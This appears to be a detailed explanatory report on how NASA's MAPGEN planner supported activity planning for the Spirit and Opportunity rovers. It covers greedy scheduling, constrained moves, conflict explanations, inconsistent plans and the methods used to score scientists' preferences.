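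If the program places T1 first, T1 starts at its preferred time of 20. T2 can then start no earlier than 35, so it starts five minutes late. If the program places T2 first, T2 starts at its preferred time of 30. T1 must then end by 30, so it starts at 15, five minutes early.

The method is greedy, meaning it makes each choice without accounting for the effect on later ones. Here the total deviation is five minutes whichever activity is placed first, so the order affects only which activity moves. Starting T1 at 17 and T2 at 32 would split the same five minutes between them, but the greedy method never produces this compromise because it always starts the first activity it places at its preferred time.

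In other cases, the order also affects the total. Suppose there is a T3 that has the same constraints and reference time as T2 and may overlap with it. If T1 goes first, T2 and T3 each start five minutes late, for a total of ten minutes. If T2 goes first, T1 starts five minutes early and the other two start on time, for a total of five. A scientist who cared about the timing of T2 and T3 would prefer the second schedule, but would have no way to know that the result depended on the order in which the program went through the list.

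The planner also used the reference schedule to order activities that could not overlap, choosing the order that kept them closer to their reference times. The TAP could therefore give activities in the hopper approximate times and let the planner complete the plan. If the TAP moved an activity to 14:00, that became its new reference time, and MAPGEN kept it there until a constraint required a change or the TAP moved it again. When one activity displaced another, the displaced activity presumably also stayed at its new time, even if the TAP later removed the first.

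### Testing the shortcuts

Planning by priority and staying close to a reference schedule are shortcuts that replace a search for the best plan with a simple rule. *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* tested how well such rules work. The researchers could not easily switch these rules off in MAPGEN, so they built a similar but simpler planner. They gave it 500 artificial problems, each with 40 activities to schedule between 10:00 and 16:00.

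One version of the planner chose activities at random, another chose them by priority, and a third also tried to keep them close to preferred times. Choosing by priority improved the results more as activities became longer and fewer of them fit. This is not surprising, because the score gave points for priority and the random version did not use it. The scoring did not quite match the mission's rule, since each level was worth ten times the one below, so eleven activities at the fourth level would outweigh one at the fifth. Such cases were probably rare, because each level had only eight activities on average.

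In the results for preferred times, staying close to a reference schedule helped considerably when activities were short, but much less once they could be longer. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the benefit shrank, and explained that longer activities leave fewer places to put anything.

A rough calculation supports this explanation, assuming the durations are in seconds. With a maximum duration of 500, the average activity lasts just under five minutes, and all 40 take about three of the six hours available. With a maximum of 1,500, the average is 13 minutes, and the total is almost nine hours. The benefit therefore dropped at about the point where the activities no longer all fit, which was the normal situation for the rovers.

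The researchers also tried linear programming, a mathematical method that chooses all the times together instead of one after another. In the example with T3, it would find the schedule with a total deviation of five minutes regardless of the order of the list. It increased computing time by about 41 percent on average, and it helped little when the activities were long.

These results suggest that the reference schedule did little to give scientists their preferred times on a crowded sol. The evidence is indirect, because the test used a simplified planner and a reference schedule that linear programming had already optimized. The study also did not measure the other benefit of minimal perturbation, that a TAP could still recognize the plan after the program changed it.

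### Moving an activity by hand

Changes by the TAP complicated the search. A backtracking planner relies on a record of its own decisions, but a person can change the plan at any time, for reasons not in that record. MAPGEN therefore needed a way to accept these changes while keeping the plan consistent, as EUROPA required.

The TAP changed an activity's time mainly through the constrained move, dragging the activity along the timeline while MAPGEN kept it within its permitted range. When the TAP let go, MAPGEN fixed the activity at its new time and moved any activities that depended on it as little as possible, which required no search.

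In the earlier example, the hour of arm work starts at 9:30 and the drive at 10:30. If the TAP drags the arm work to 10:15, it ends at 11:15, so MAPGEN moves the drive to 11:15. Bresina and colleagues describe this as "pushing" the other activity ahead. The arm work cannot start after 11:00, because the drive has to start by 12:00.

If the scientists now drop the requirement to finish the arm work by 12:30, the rover could do that work after the drive, but a constrained move still stops the arm work at 11:00. The planner had put the arm work first to meet the old deadline, and this expedient constraint remains in the plan after the deadline is removed. The TAP could keep pushing the drive later but could not drag the arm work past it.

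For this situation, the developers added the super-move, which relaxed the expedient constraints until the TAP finished moving the activity. The TAP could drag the arm work past the drive to, say, 13:00. MAPGEN then had to order the activities again because the flight rule against moving the arm during a drive still applied, but it could now put the drive first.

A super-move gave the TAP more freedom than a constrained move but made the result less predictable. A constrained move kept the activities in the same order, so the TAP could expect the others to shift only in time. After a super-move, the program had to make new ordering decisions, which could affect activities the TAP had not touched. The TAP also had to know which move to use, but an activity that stopped at a limit looked the same whether the limit came from a scientist's requirement or from an arbitrary choice by the program.

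### The computer and the heaters

A scientist who requested a picture did not also have to request the support activities that made it possible, such as turning on the rover's computer or heating the camera. MAPGEN added these automatically when it completed an activity, and adjusted them when the activity moved.

In the heater example from the discussion of EUROPA, the heating takes 30 minutes and must end no more than five minutes before the camera starts. Suppose the heating starts at 9:00 and the camera at 9:30. If the TAP drags the camera to 9:40, the heating must start between 9:05 and 9:10. MAPGEN therefore moves the heating from its reference time of 9:00 to 9:05, the smallest change that works.

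The computer was more complicated, because several activities could share one period when it was on. If the rover takes pictures at 10:00 and 10:20, the computer can stay on between them. But if the TAP moves the second picture to 13:00, the computer would have to stay on for three hours or shut down and start again. Moving one picture can therefore change how many times the computer has to start, as well as when. A simple temporal network can adjust the times of activities but cannot add or remove them, so adding or removing startups needed separate logic. The developers presumably put it in MAPGEN's component for reasoning specific to these rovers.

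MAPGEN handled the computer automatically, so the TAP did not have to correct the computer's schedule after every move but still had to check the effect on the battery in APGEN.

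## How did planners steer MAPGEN and edit its plans?

A TAP could have MAPGEN build the whole plan, add some requests to the plan so far, or put one activity near a chosen time. According to Bresina and colleagues, users wanted to adjust how much of the work they automated, and MAPGEN had a command for each of these three levels.

| Command | What the TAP decided | What the planner decided |
|---|---|---|
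| Plan all | Nothing further | Which requests to include, their order and their times |
| Plan selected goals | Which requests to try next | Whether they fit, their order and their times |
| Place selected goals | One request and its approximate time | Whether it fit, and how close it could get to that time |

The TAP could also "unplan" an activity, which returned it to the hopper.

### Why TAPs rarely asked for a whole plan

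MAPGEN's designers had decided against a purely push-button planner, but "plan all" came close to one. It fitted in nearly as many observations as possible, yet TAPs rarely used it. Bresina and colleagues explain that its plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. The plans also often failed to reflect preferences that nobody had entered into the program.

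Suppose a geologist at the meeting asks why a panorama is scheduled for 15:00 instead of noon. A TAP who placed the drive first, then the arm work, and then put the panorama in the next suitable gap can answer immediately. If the automated planner built the whole plan, the reason might be a long series of choices about the order of low-level activities. Even if 15:00 was a good time for the panorama, the TAP would have to work out why from the finished plan while colleagues waited.

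Bresina and colleagues do not say how often "rarely" means, and they quote no TAPs. Their account is still believable, because they built the planner and had little reason to play down its most automated feature.

TAPs often used "plan selected goals" instead. A TAP might start with the relay sessions, whose times depended on the satellites' orbits, and then add the drive. Next, the TAP could add the pictures from the rover's new position, then the arm work, and finally the sky measurements, which could go almost anywhere in the plan. After each step, the TAP could look at the timeline, check the energy in APGEN and move anything that looked wrong.

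According to Bresina and colleagues, repeating this command produced much the same result as planning everything at once. The main benefit was therefore probably the TAP's familiarity with the plan rather than a better selection of observations. Having watched the plan grow and corrected it along the way, the TAP knew it better by the time of the meeting, which mattered because the TAP had to defend the plan and sign off on it.

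Working in pieces also gave the TAP a complete plan at almost any time. After each command, the plan met its timing constraints and included its support activities, even if some requests were still in the hopper. If time ran out, the TAP could present that plan, provided the battery could support it. Someone who builds a plan by hand and checks it only at the end has no such plan halfway through.

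The TAP could also steer the planner by choosing the order in which to add requests, since early requests had more room in the plan. But the planner arranged those requests without considering later ones, which caused some of the ordering conflicts described above.

"Place selected goals" gave the TAP the most control, but only over one activity at a time. It was useful when the TAP knew roughly when an activity should happen but did not want to work out the exact minute. Bresina and colleagues do not report how often TAPs used this command.

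### What the scientists had not told the software

MAPGEN could follow only the preferences that people entered, and its language for expressing them was narrow. *Communicating Intent for Planning and Scheduling Tasks*, by Shalin, Wales and Bass, describes a request from the atmospheric scientists, much of which this language could not express. The scientists wanted to measure the sky and the ground with the panoramic camera and the thermal emission spectrometer, as part of their long-term monitoring of the atmosphere.

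In their notes, the scientists asked for the two instruments to work within 15 minutes of each other, "if possible". They also wanted the observation to be at least 30 minutes apart from similar camera measurements, but labeled this a soft constraint. If there was too much data to send, the team should drop the interferograms, a bulkier form of the spectrometer's data, and keep only the simpler spectra. The scientists preferred to point the instruments north, but any direction would do.

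If someone entered the 15 minutes in MAPGEN as a hard limit, the planner might reject the whole observation to protect a preference that the scientists would gladly have given up. If they left it out, nothing would make the planner keep the two measurements together. The advice about interferograms was not about timing, so it did not fit in a network of timing constraints. A person who had read the notes could save the observation by making it smaller.

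The scientists wrote these notes in the Science Activity Planner (SAP), the program they used to prepare their requests. SAP had fields for an observation's purpose, method, scientific hypothesis and other remarks. Shalin and colleagues, who had helped design these fields, report that most groups of scientists made little or only some use of them. During the mission, they saw the science team tease one group for a description so detailed that it resembled an abstract for publication.

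The instrument specialists, who had to turn the requests into commands, responded by coming to work several hours early to hear the scientists' discussions. Shalin and colleagues suspect that people don't like to write down what seems obvious to everyone in the room. This is a problem for any planner that relies on written preferences, because a richer language for them helps only if people use it.

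Some of the missing information went into the observations' names. *Requesting Distant Robotic Action*, which Wales, Shalin and Bass published in 2007, gives the example `Pancam_Tau_Anytime`. "Pancam" is the panoramic camera, "Tau" stands for a method of measuring dust in the atmosphere by photographing the sun, and "Anytime" means the time of day does not matter. Another name, `Post-MB_MI_5position_ElCapitan`, specifies five microscopic images of the rock El Capitan, to be taken after the Mössbauer spectrometer has measured it.

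These names appeared on MAPGEN's timeline, where colors showed the scientists' priorities. A TAP looking for something to move could therefore see that the dust measurement was flexible and that the microscopic images had to follow another measurement. MAPGEN could enforce that order only if someone had also entered it as a constraint.

The naming system came out of field tests that began in 2001. Teams in those tests often named a request after its target alone, which was confusing when they wanted to do several things to the same rock. The engineers would have preferred numbers, but Wales and colleagues, who had recommended the naming system, argue that meaningful names made planning and scheduling more efficient. They give examples but no measurement of the time saved.

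### Choosing what to leave out

The requests that reached the TAP often needed more energy than the rover had, partly because the mission encouraged scientists to ask for too much. Linde (2004), in *Planning Mars Memory*, adds that the scientists also found SAP's estimates conservative and came to produce plans that needed well over 100 percent of the power SAP showed as available.

Linde was part of a NASA Ames team that observed, filmed and interviewed the mission's scientists and engineers. Her colleagues included Wales, Shalin, William Clancey and Zara Mirmalek, so several of the best-known accounts of the mission's working life come from the same fieldwork. The team was independent of MAPGEN's developers but not of NASA, and some of its members had helped design the work they were observing.

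MAPGEN used a somewhat more accurate model of the rover's resources than SAP. Wales and colleagues report that low-priority observations dropped out at this stage if they did not fit. Aghevli and colleagues emphasize negotiation, in which scientists might give up an observation for more rover time on a later sol. The two accounts are compatible because priorities set the default for what to cut, and people could negotiate when they did not like the result.

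Linde describes an informal system of fairness that also affected what the scientists asked for. They noticed when one group's requests had gone undone for several sols, and sometimes argued for that group's turn even if they belonged to another. The atmospheric scientists were especially likely to have to wait, because they could study the sky from anywhere, while a geologist might have only one chance at a particular rock before the rover drove away.

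MAPGEN planned one sol at a time, so it could not detect that an observation had already been postponed three times. The scientists had to remember this and raise the observation's priority. SAP did not help much, because it could not automatically carry requests over to the next sol.

During the extended mission, the scientists made their own templates for planning four sols together. Shalin and colleagues reproduce one for a sol with a drive. Its color code marks some observations as the only ones of their kind in the four sols, with the instruction "Don't delete!" It marks others as linked to work on another sol. The planner treated two short observations with the same priority as equally easy to drop, but the template showed that dropping one might spoil a four-sol set, while the other would be repeated later.

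Planners also had to decide whether to remove an observation or shrink it. Shalin and colleagues point out that removal is much quicker to consider. If ten observations have four adjustable settings each, there are ten observations to remove but forty settings to change, and the settings can be combined in a huge number of ways. MAPGEN's automated planner also accepted or rejected each request as a whole, so someone who knew the science had to suggest, for example, that a panorama could lose its last few frames.

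Much of this knowledge came from meetings. According to a review in The Space Review, Janet Vertesi's book *Seeing Like a Rover* takes readers into the Science Operations Working Group, where the team planned the rovers' next activities. Vertesi, a Princeton sociologist, was embedded with the mission for an extended time and is more of an outsider than the Ames observers. One of the book's insights, according to the review, is that planning a rover's day can be as hard as planning a spacecraft's single flight past a planet.

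In the blog post *My first day roving on Mars*, a planner who had just joined Opportunity's team describes a job that combined the TAP's role with integrating the command sequences. The planner was to sit in on the morning meeting where the scientists set their goals, then work out a plan with specialists in the instruments, temperatures, data and driving. They would settle questions such as which pictures to take, where to drive and whether there was enough power.

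One TAP, describing a first shift, found training documents of limited use and started by watching over experienced planners' shoulders. A single account can't show how TAPs in general worked, but this one fits the other accounts, in which a good plan depended on things a TAP learned from colleagues.

### Editing and trying alternatives

The TAP could change an activity in an existing plan by dragging it, filling in a form or choosing a command from a menu. When the TAP moved a picture, the camera's heating moved with it, so the TAP could concentrate on whether the picture's new place in the plan was better.

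MAPGEN also handled the rovers' computers, which removed another chore for planners. SpaceNews reported in 2004 that the program even determined when the rovers woke up. The same article quotes Bob Kanefsky, an Ames engineer on the mission staff, who said that the way MAPGEN handled rules and constraints made complex plans straightforward to build and modify. Kanefsky knew the work well, but he was not a disinterested user, since Bresina and colleagues list him as a member of the MAPGEN team. The same was true of Brian Chafin, the TAP who had praised the program's speed before the landings.

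There is also some indirect evidence that the constrained move was useful. The Ames group that designed the next planning tool kept it, even though they changed much of how people and software shared the work.

Unplanning made mistakes easy to undo. If an observation caused trouble, the TAP could put it back in the hopper, try something else and ask for it again later. Rajan told SpaceNews that planners could go through numerous versions of a plan to make sure it captured what the scientists wanted.

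If the half hour MAPGEN took in the contest before the landings was at all typical, a TAP had time to compare a few alternatives, such as a longer drive with fewer pictures and a shorter one with more.

The same tools helped when information arrived late. For example, the TAP might learn an hour before the approval meeting that a relay session will start ten minutes earlier than expected. The TAP can then change the session's time, let MAPGEN move whatever depends on it, and unplan one low-priority picture if the battery is now too low. Most of the plan stays the same, so the TAP does not have to relearn it before the meeting.

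But the TAP still had to think of the alternatives. Bresina and colleagues list questions they wanted future software to answer, including what to remove to make time for more arm work or a longer drive, and which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole did not. With MAPGEN, the TAP had to find out by trial and error, such as by unplanning an activity, trying to add the arm work and seeing whether it fit.

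When five observations are candidates for removal, there are 31 possible combinations to remove. Removing them strictly in order of priority takes at most five attempts, but it might remove an observation that the scientists could not easily repeat. MAPGEN made each attempt quick, and the TAP relied on experience to choose which combinations to try. The developers also wanted future software to offer several plans that differed in important ways, so that a TAP could see what kinds of plan were possible.

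### Ninety days of observation

While the developers were supporting MAPGEN, human-computer interaction specialists from NASA Ames studied the mission's operations for ninety days. Aghevli and colleagues explain that the team wanted to understand how people and software together produced a plan and a set of commands each day, whatever role any particular technology played. The team therefore looked at the whole process, including the steps before and after MAPGEN, and asked how people used the tools and how they would have liked to use them.

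Aghevli and colleagues cite a 2004 publication led by Irene Tollinger for this study, probably her conference paper with McCurdy and colleagues. That paper draws on a large amount of mission data but is about how groups use collaborative tools. The observers' findings about MAPGEN appear mainly in later papers about its replacement.

*The design of efficient ground software tools* (McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera, 2006) mentions hundreds of hours of observation and operations experience. It concludes that the underlying technology was solid but had been held back by too little attention to human-computer interaction. McCurdy and colleagues were then promoting their own new interface, SPIFe, and the Ames human-computer interaction team had also designed the Constraint Editor, so the team was not a neutral judge of the older tools. But few people outside the mission had watched so much of the work.

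Planners' most specific complaint about the planning itself was that activities moved on the screen for no apparent reason. Aghevli and colleagues call this disconcerting even when the software is correcting a real violation. They conclude that a person creating or changing a plan needs almost complete control over where activities go, and needs to know why the software has moved one.

MAPGEN's developers had worked hard to keep changes small, but minimal perturbation limited how far activities moved without showing the TAP why they had moved. Suppose a TAP drags a picture to a time ten minutes later, and a measurement on the other side of the screen shifts by five minutes. Even if this is the smallest change that satisfies every constraint, it looks like a mistake when the constraint linking the two activities is not visible, and the TAP may have to stop and investigate it.

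MAPGEN's use of APGEN's screens probably made this worse. In APGEN, an activity stayed where a person put it, so users had little need to see why one had moved. MAPGEN's users saw much the same display, but now the program could move activities too. SPIFe's designers assumed from the start that an automated planner would be making changes.

In a related request, users told Bresina and colleagues that they wanted to limit what the program could change. A TAP might want to protect the morning while the planner rearranged the afternoon, or keep certain activities fixed. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, Bresina and Morris's 2007 review of the experience, discusses the program in terms of task, control and awareness. The unexplained movements involve both control and awareness, because a TAP may be happy to let the software move an activity if they know why, but will otherwise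 want to keep it still.

Aghevli and colleagues do not report how often activities jumped, how many TAPs complained or how much time they lost. The complaint is still credible because Bresina, Morris and Kanefsky, who had worked on MAPGEN, co-wrote the paper with members of the human-computer interaction team.

### From one tool to the next

A plan went from SAP to the Constraint Editor, then to MAPGEN, and finally to the programs for writing command sequences. Aghevli and colleagues report that different tools often did the same small task differently, so people had to learn it more than once.

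More seriously, most transfers between tools went in only one direction. Each program translated a file from the previous program, worked on it and wrote another file for the next. People called this arrangement a "string of pearls". It worked well enough if everyone finished each step before the next began, but once a plan had moved on, changes that needed an earlier tool were difficult to make.

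This limited the late changes that MAPGEN otherwise made easy. A TAP could quickly move a picture of a rock to the afternoon or remove it from the plan. But if a scientist decided at the approval meeting that the camera should point at a different rock, somebody might have to go back to SAP, which had the images for choosing targets. The new request would then have to pass through the later tools, and any adjustments the TAP had made to the old one might be lost.

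The staff schedule probably added to the difficulty. According to a NASA Ames page from before the landings, the scientists were to go off shift as the engineers came on. A TAP with a question about a request might therefore have found its writer about to leave.

People filled some of these gaps themselves. Shalin and colleagues saw scientists carry printed pictures to the instrument specialists and rover drivers so they could point to a target and describe it. When a scientist was interested in a whole dark patch or the edge of a rock, the printout showed this better than the file, because SAP recorded a target as a single pixel.

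Mirmalek found similar improvisation when she studied the team's struggle to live and work in two Martian time zones. *Making Time on Mars* (2020), a summary of her book from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, mentions breakdowns in technology and communication, informal workarounds and extra work to support the technology. Her subject was not MAPGEN, so this is only indirect evidence about activity planning. But the TAPs worked in the same organization, and although MAPGEN saved them hours of checking constraints, it could still depend on a colleague bringing a printout down the hall.

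## What happened when planners wanted something the software would not allow?

MAPGEN always kept the plan in EUROPA consistent, so it blocked any move or request that would have broken a constraint. The TAP could see that something was blocking the change, but MAPGEN gave no usable explanation of what it was.

A TAP needed to know why the software blocked a change to decide what to do next. Suppose an arm measurement will not move past 11:00. If a scientist set that limit, the TAP can ask whether it still matters. If the planning software arbitrarily put the measurement before the drive, the TAP can try a super-move. If the limit follows from a flight rule and the fixed time of a relay session, dragging the measurement further wastes time.

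Bresina and colleagues write that the clearest lesson from their observations is the need for better explanations. They add that explanations would also have helped greatly during training.

### Why TAPs could not use the explanations

MAPGEN had one form of explanation, the nogood, which lists constraints that cannot all hold together. TAPs found nogoods useful in the Constraint Editor. *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) explains that the Constraint Editor contained only the scientists' constraints and dealt with whole activities, not their parts. A nogood there might consist of three lines: a two-hour drive starts at 11:00 or later, a picture comes after the drive, and the picture must start by 12:30. Anyone who knows the plan can read this and ask the scientists which requirement to relax.

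During planning, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used nogoods, to debug the program. Some of those constraints were orderings that the planning software had added itself and that MAPGEN did not display, so a TAP could know every request in the plan and still be unaware of the constraint that caused the problem.

A new activity might conflict with the plan before the planner tried any position for it, or only at the time the TAP had chosen. It might also fail at every available position for a different reason each time, so that no single nogood explained the refusal. In a plan with five gaps, for example, one might be too short, another too late in the day and a third too close to a relay session, and a full explanation would have to cover all five. Bresina and Morris worked on conflicts that arose before the planner tried any position, which seemed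 to puzzle TAPs often.

### Making the explanation shorter

To fix this, the developers compressed the nogood in two steps. The first step replaced the many constraints on an activity's parts with one statement of how long the whole activity takes. The second combined runs of these durations and the scientists' constraints into single chunks, since the TAP should already know both. This made the planner's hidden orderings easier to see. Bresina and colleagues report that, on examples from the mission, the two steps typically cut a nogood to about a tenth of its length.

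Bresina and Morris give an example based on a real planning problem from the mission. The scientists wanted two long measurements with the alpha particle X-ray spectrometer (APXS), followed by one with the Mössbauer spectrometer. Both instruments are on the rover's arm. The plan already contained the last two measurements when the TAP tried to add the first, and MAPGEN could not fit it in.

The original nogood had 49 links. The researchers were using a simplified model of the rover, which reduced it to 30, and compression reduced those to nine. Converted from seconds and rounded, the conflict looks like this:

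| What had to fit before the relay session | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| First APXS measurement | 8 h 39 min |
| Second APXS measurement | 8 h 11 min |
| Moving the arm and switching on the Mössbauer spectrometer | 4 min |
| Gap between switching it on and the relay session | 7 min |
| **Total needed** | **17 h 1 min** |
| **Time from the start of the plan to the relay session** | **12 h 28 min** |

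The plan was about four and a half hours too short. But the planner had required the Mössbauer spectrometer to be on before the relay session only to keep the two from overlapping, and no scientist had asked for that order.

The research software's explanation of the conflict had two parts. The first was that the new request required the second APXS measurement to start at least 31,159 seconds into the plan, to make room. The second was that the measurement could start no later than 14,794 seconds into the plan, because of the planner's ordering combined with constraints that the TAP was expected to know. This is much easier to follow than 49 links, but the message gave the times without the word "seconds", and few people would recognize 31,159 as eight hours and 39 minutes.

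Bresina and colleagues had also considered a third step, because a chain of planner orderings could pass through much of the plan before returning to the activity in question. The software could reduce such a chain to a statement that the planner had placed one activity before another. They recognized that this statement could itself confuse the TAP if, for example, the two activities were a morning picture and an evening measurement with no obvious connection. They proposed letting the TAP expand any part of the summary to see the detail behind it.

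### From explanations to advice

Even a TAP who understood this conflict could not delete the ordering that caused it, because MAPGEN had no command for that. Unplanning an activity removed its orderings, but MAPGEN then added new ones to keep the remaining activities in the same sequence. If A had to come before B and B before C, removing B could still leave A required to come before C.

The research software therefore recommended which activities to remove and replan. It listed the pairs of activities in the nogood that could not overlap, then looked for a small set that included at least one activity from each pair. In the example, the Mössbauer measurement could not overlap with the second APXS measurement or the relay session. It was in both pairs, so removing it was enough.

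The recommendation was to unplan the Mössbauer measurement, add the first APXS measurement, and then replan the Mössbauer measurement. The planner then put the Mössbauer measurement after the relay session, and the plan gained an observation without losing any. The two APXS measurements still took almost 17 hours, so the second must have continued during the relay session, which the rules apparently allowed.

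The software did not test its recommendations before showing them, so they could fail because of another conflict in the plan. The researchers left this testing to the TAP, partly because a TAP learns about a problem by resolving one conflict at a time. When no rearrangement worked, somebody had to decide which planned activities to give up, and Bresina and Morris thought that decision called for human scientific judgment.

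This partly answered the trade-off questions that TAPs had to settle by trial and error, such as what to remove to make room for a longer drive. But it dealt only with timing conflicts, and a longer drive also uses more energy, which EUROPA did not model. It also could only keep or remove whole activities, so it could not work out which frames of a panorama would fit. The developers were working on the broader questions with Karen Myers and Michael Wolverton of the research institute SRI by extending earlier planners that could take advice from users.

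### Keeping a broken plan for a while

Sometimes the TAP understood the conflict and wanted to leave it in the plan temporarily. Suppose the scientists at the approval meeting were considering moving a measurement from before the drive to after it. The TAP would want to try the new order and check the battery before anyone changed the constraint that the measurement come first. With MAPGEN, someone had to change the constraint before the TAP could try the new order, even if the battery then turned out to be unable to support it.

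Aghevli and colleagues write that users of such a tool need, among other things, to be able to work with inconsistent plans. People negotiate while they plan, so the plan on the screen may be partway between one agreed version and the next. MAPGEN already allowed this for energy, since it only reported battery problems and left the TAP to correct them. This posed no danger to the rover because only the activity plan on Earth was temporarily wrong.

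The super-move gave TAPs some of this freedom for one activity at a time. Bresina and Morris also describe a "relaxed enforcement mode" in MAPGEN, which deleted all the planner's orderings. The TAP could then drag a drive so that it overlapped with arm work, although the program still enforced the scientists' constraints. When the TAP returned to full enforcement, the program added whatever orderings the flight rules required. Bresina and Morris do not report how often TAPs used this mode during the mission.

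Bresina and colleagues also considered isolating the inconsistent part of the plan, so that EUROPA could keep working on the rest, and letting the TAP disable chosen rules and constraints and enable them again later. The second option suited EUROPA because, with one of the conflicting constraints disabled, the remaining network could be consistent and EUROPA could calculate ranges as usual. But the TAP would first have to know which constraint to disable, so this option would have been of limited use without better explanations.

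The developers designed the switch for MAPGEN but never got the chance to build it. They give no specific reason, but they say that some planned features never became a top priority, and that the mission's controls on software changes often prevented them from fixing shortcomings during operations.

Operations staff described a related problem five years into the mission. According to Barrett and colleagues, the timing constraints between science activities made small changes to a plan easy but large ones harder. For instance, moving an observation from one sol to another violated constraints already in the plan. Such changes were possible but difficult, and people rarely requested them because there was so little time. This account is useful evidence because Barrett and colleagues worked at JPL and were describing the whole operations process, not promoting a replacement for MAPGEN. They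 do not say how many of the unrequested changes would have improved the plan.

### When breaking the rule is right

Some violations should stay in the final plan. Aghevli and colleagues point out that people may authorize exceptions to operating rules during negotiations, and may relax a rule for special circumstances. They give no example from the rovers, but suppose the arm jams while extended, and a rule forbids driving unless the arm is folded away. If the rover is in shade and running out of power, driving into sunlight with the arm out may be safer than staying put.

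The software's version of a rule can also be wrong, as it was where EUROPA's model did not match the mission's activity dictionary. If someone finds an error two hours before the approval meeting, there is no time to correct and retest the model.

Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy (2011), in *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)*, report that people accept violations in many cases. Some are one-time exceptions, but more often the cause is an error or omission in the model or the constraints. In SPIFe, the interface that Ames developed after MAPGEN, a user can formally waive a violation and give a reason, which the software saves with the plan. Such frequent errors would be a serious reason not to treat a model as final. But the report comes from SPIFe's own developers, gives no counts and covers several missions, including the International Space Station, so it can't show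 how often MAPGEN blocked a safe plan.

There was also a good case for active enforcement. Ari Jónsson, one of MAPGEN's developers, told SpaceNews that the program enforced flight and mission rules uniformly for the two rovers. This meant that rules were applied as strictly at the end of a night shift as at the beginning. With a thousand activities in the plan, a tired TAP could easily miss one violation in a long list or forget to turn a rule back on. Frequent false alarms would make this worse, because people who repeatedly dismiss wrong warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it.

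However, MAPGEN was only one of several safety checks. The plan still had to be approved at a meeting and its command sequences validated, so it was reasonable to let a TAP keep an inconsistent plan for half an hour. A permanent exception needs more protection because later reviewers have to know it is deliberate. Recording a waiver makes this clear and keeps the rule in force for the rest of the plan, whereas disabling the rule could hide a second, unintended violation.

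Bresina and colleagues do not report what TAPs did when the mission approved something MAPGEN would not accept. The TAPs may have made the change after the plan left MAPGEN. Barrett and colleagues describe engineers annotating the finished schedule in a spreadsheet to add commands for things MAPGEN did not model. EUROPA would no longer have protected the plan against side effects from an exception made at that stage.

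### "As far apart as possible"

Planners also had requests that broke no rule but that MAPGEN could not express, such as spacing three images of the atmosphere as far apart as possible. If they required gaps of between 30 minutes and six hours, images at 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00 satisfied the constraint, and so did images at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00. MAPGEN treated both sets as equally good, although the second covers much more of the day.

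A TAP could approximate the preference by tightening the hard limits. If the images still fit with a minimum gap of two hours, the TAP could try three hours, and so on, returning to a shorter gap if one failed. Bresina and colleagues considered this too primitive and too slow for operations. In their 2006 study of preferences, they reported that in practice the scientists told the TAPs about some of their preferences in person, and the TAPs tried to satisfy them by fine-tuning the plan if they had time.

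For their research, the developers extended the Constraint Editor to let users mark a "sweet spot" within a permitted range. A time in the sweet spot got the full score, and the score fell in a straight line on either side. For example, a spectrometer reading might have to take place between 10:00 and 15:00, preferably at noon. If the score is 1 at noon and falls to 0 at both limits, a reading at 11:00 scores 0.5. The developers chose this form because rover scientists expressed preferences of this kind most often.

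The reading at noon might force a panorama into poor light, so the software also needed a way to compare whole schedules. The developers and their colleagues had studied four:

- **Weakest link** judges a schedule by its lowest score, and prefers the schedule whose lowest score is highest.
- **Pareto** rejects a schedule if another is at least as good on every preference and better on at least one.
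- **Utilitarian** adds up the scores and prefers the highest total.
- **Stratified egalitarian** sets a threshold and prefers a schedule that raises scores below it. No score below the threshold may fall, and scores above it may fall only as far as the threshold. One schedule beats another if this holds for any threshold.

Suppose the software has four possible schedules and scores each from 0 to 10 on three preferences:

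| Schedule | Image spacing | Reading near noon | Light for panorama | Lowest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 |

The utilitarian method chooses A, which has the highest total but nearly ruins the panorama. The weakest-link method rejects A but can't choose between B, C and D, because it considers only the lowest score. The Pareto method rejects only B, since C and D are at least as good as B on every preference.

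The stratified egalitarian method chooses D. With a threshold of 5, D beats A because it raises the panorama's score from 2 to 7 and leaves the other two at 5 or above. With a threshold of 6, D beats C because it raises the panorama's score from 5 to 7, while the noon reading falls from 8 to 6 but not below the threshold. D also beats B, since it is at least as good on everything.

The choice of method matters even for a single request. Suppose the score for each gap between images is its length in hours. Images at 9:00, 9:30 and 15:00 then have a total score of six, the same as images at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00, so the utilitarian method ranks the two sets equally. The weakest link method ranks the evenly spaced set higher, as the scientists probably intended, because its shortest gap is three hours instead of half an hour.

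In their 2006 study, the developers tested the utilitarian method, which they could turn into a linear program. The program chose activity times that maximized the total score within the limits set by the simple temporal network. It was efficient for preferences whose scores peaked at a best value and fell on either side, but it could only adjust times within a plan whose order the planner had already chosen. If the planner had put all three images before a long drive, the program could not move one after it.

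The study also gave all the scientists' preferences equal weight. On the mission, someone would have had to decide whether the atmospheric scientists' noon reading mattered as much as the geologists' panorama, which was the sort of question the scientists had been settling in meetings.

### Did any of this reach the rovers?

The explanations and recommendations ran in a stand-alone version of MAPGEN, not the one the mission used. In 2006, Bresina and Morris were still going through nogoods from the mission to find out how often the recommendations worked. They also wanted to test the explanations with users, but the few TAPs were busy running the rovers. It was therefore still unknown whether a TAP under time pressure would have found the compressed explanations helpful.

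The preference methods also belonged to a research version. When Barrett and colleagues described activity planning in 2009, TAPs were still deleting, shortening and sliding activities by hand to improve a plan, and they mentioned neither preference scores nor generated explanations. The researchers had also found that optimizing preferences helped little on crowded sols, which made it harder to justify changing a program the mission relied on every day.

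The lessons had more influence on later software. Bresina and Morris (2006), in *Mission operations planning*, report that experience with MAPGEN influenced the design of Ensemble, the set of tools that Ames and JPL were developing for the next Mars missions. According to a JPL presentation, Curiosity's planning software included a Plan Advisor in response to feedback from the Spirit and Opportunity missions. SPIFe's version lists a plan's violations and suggests fixes where it can. It does not force these fixes on planners, so they can put an activity where they want it and then look at what is wrong.

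## How did MAPGEN's role change as the mission ran on for years?

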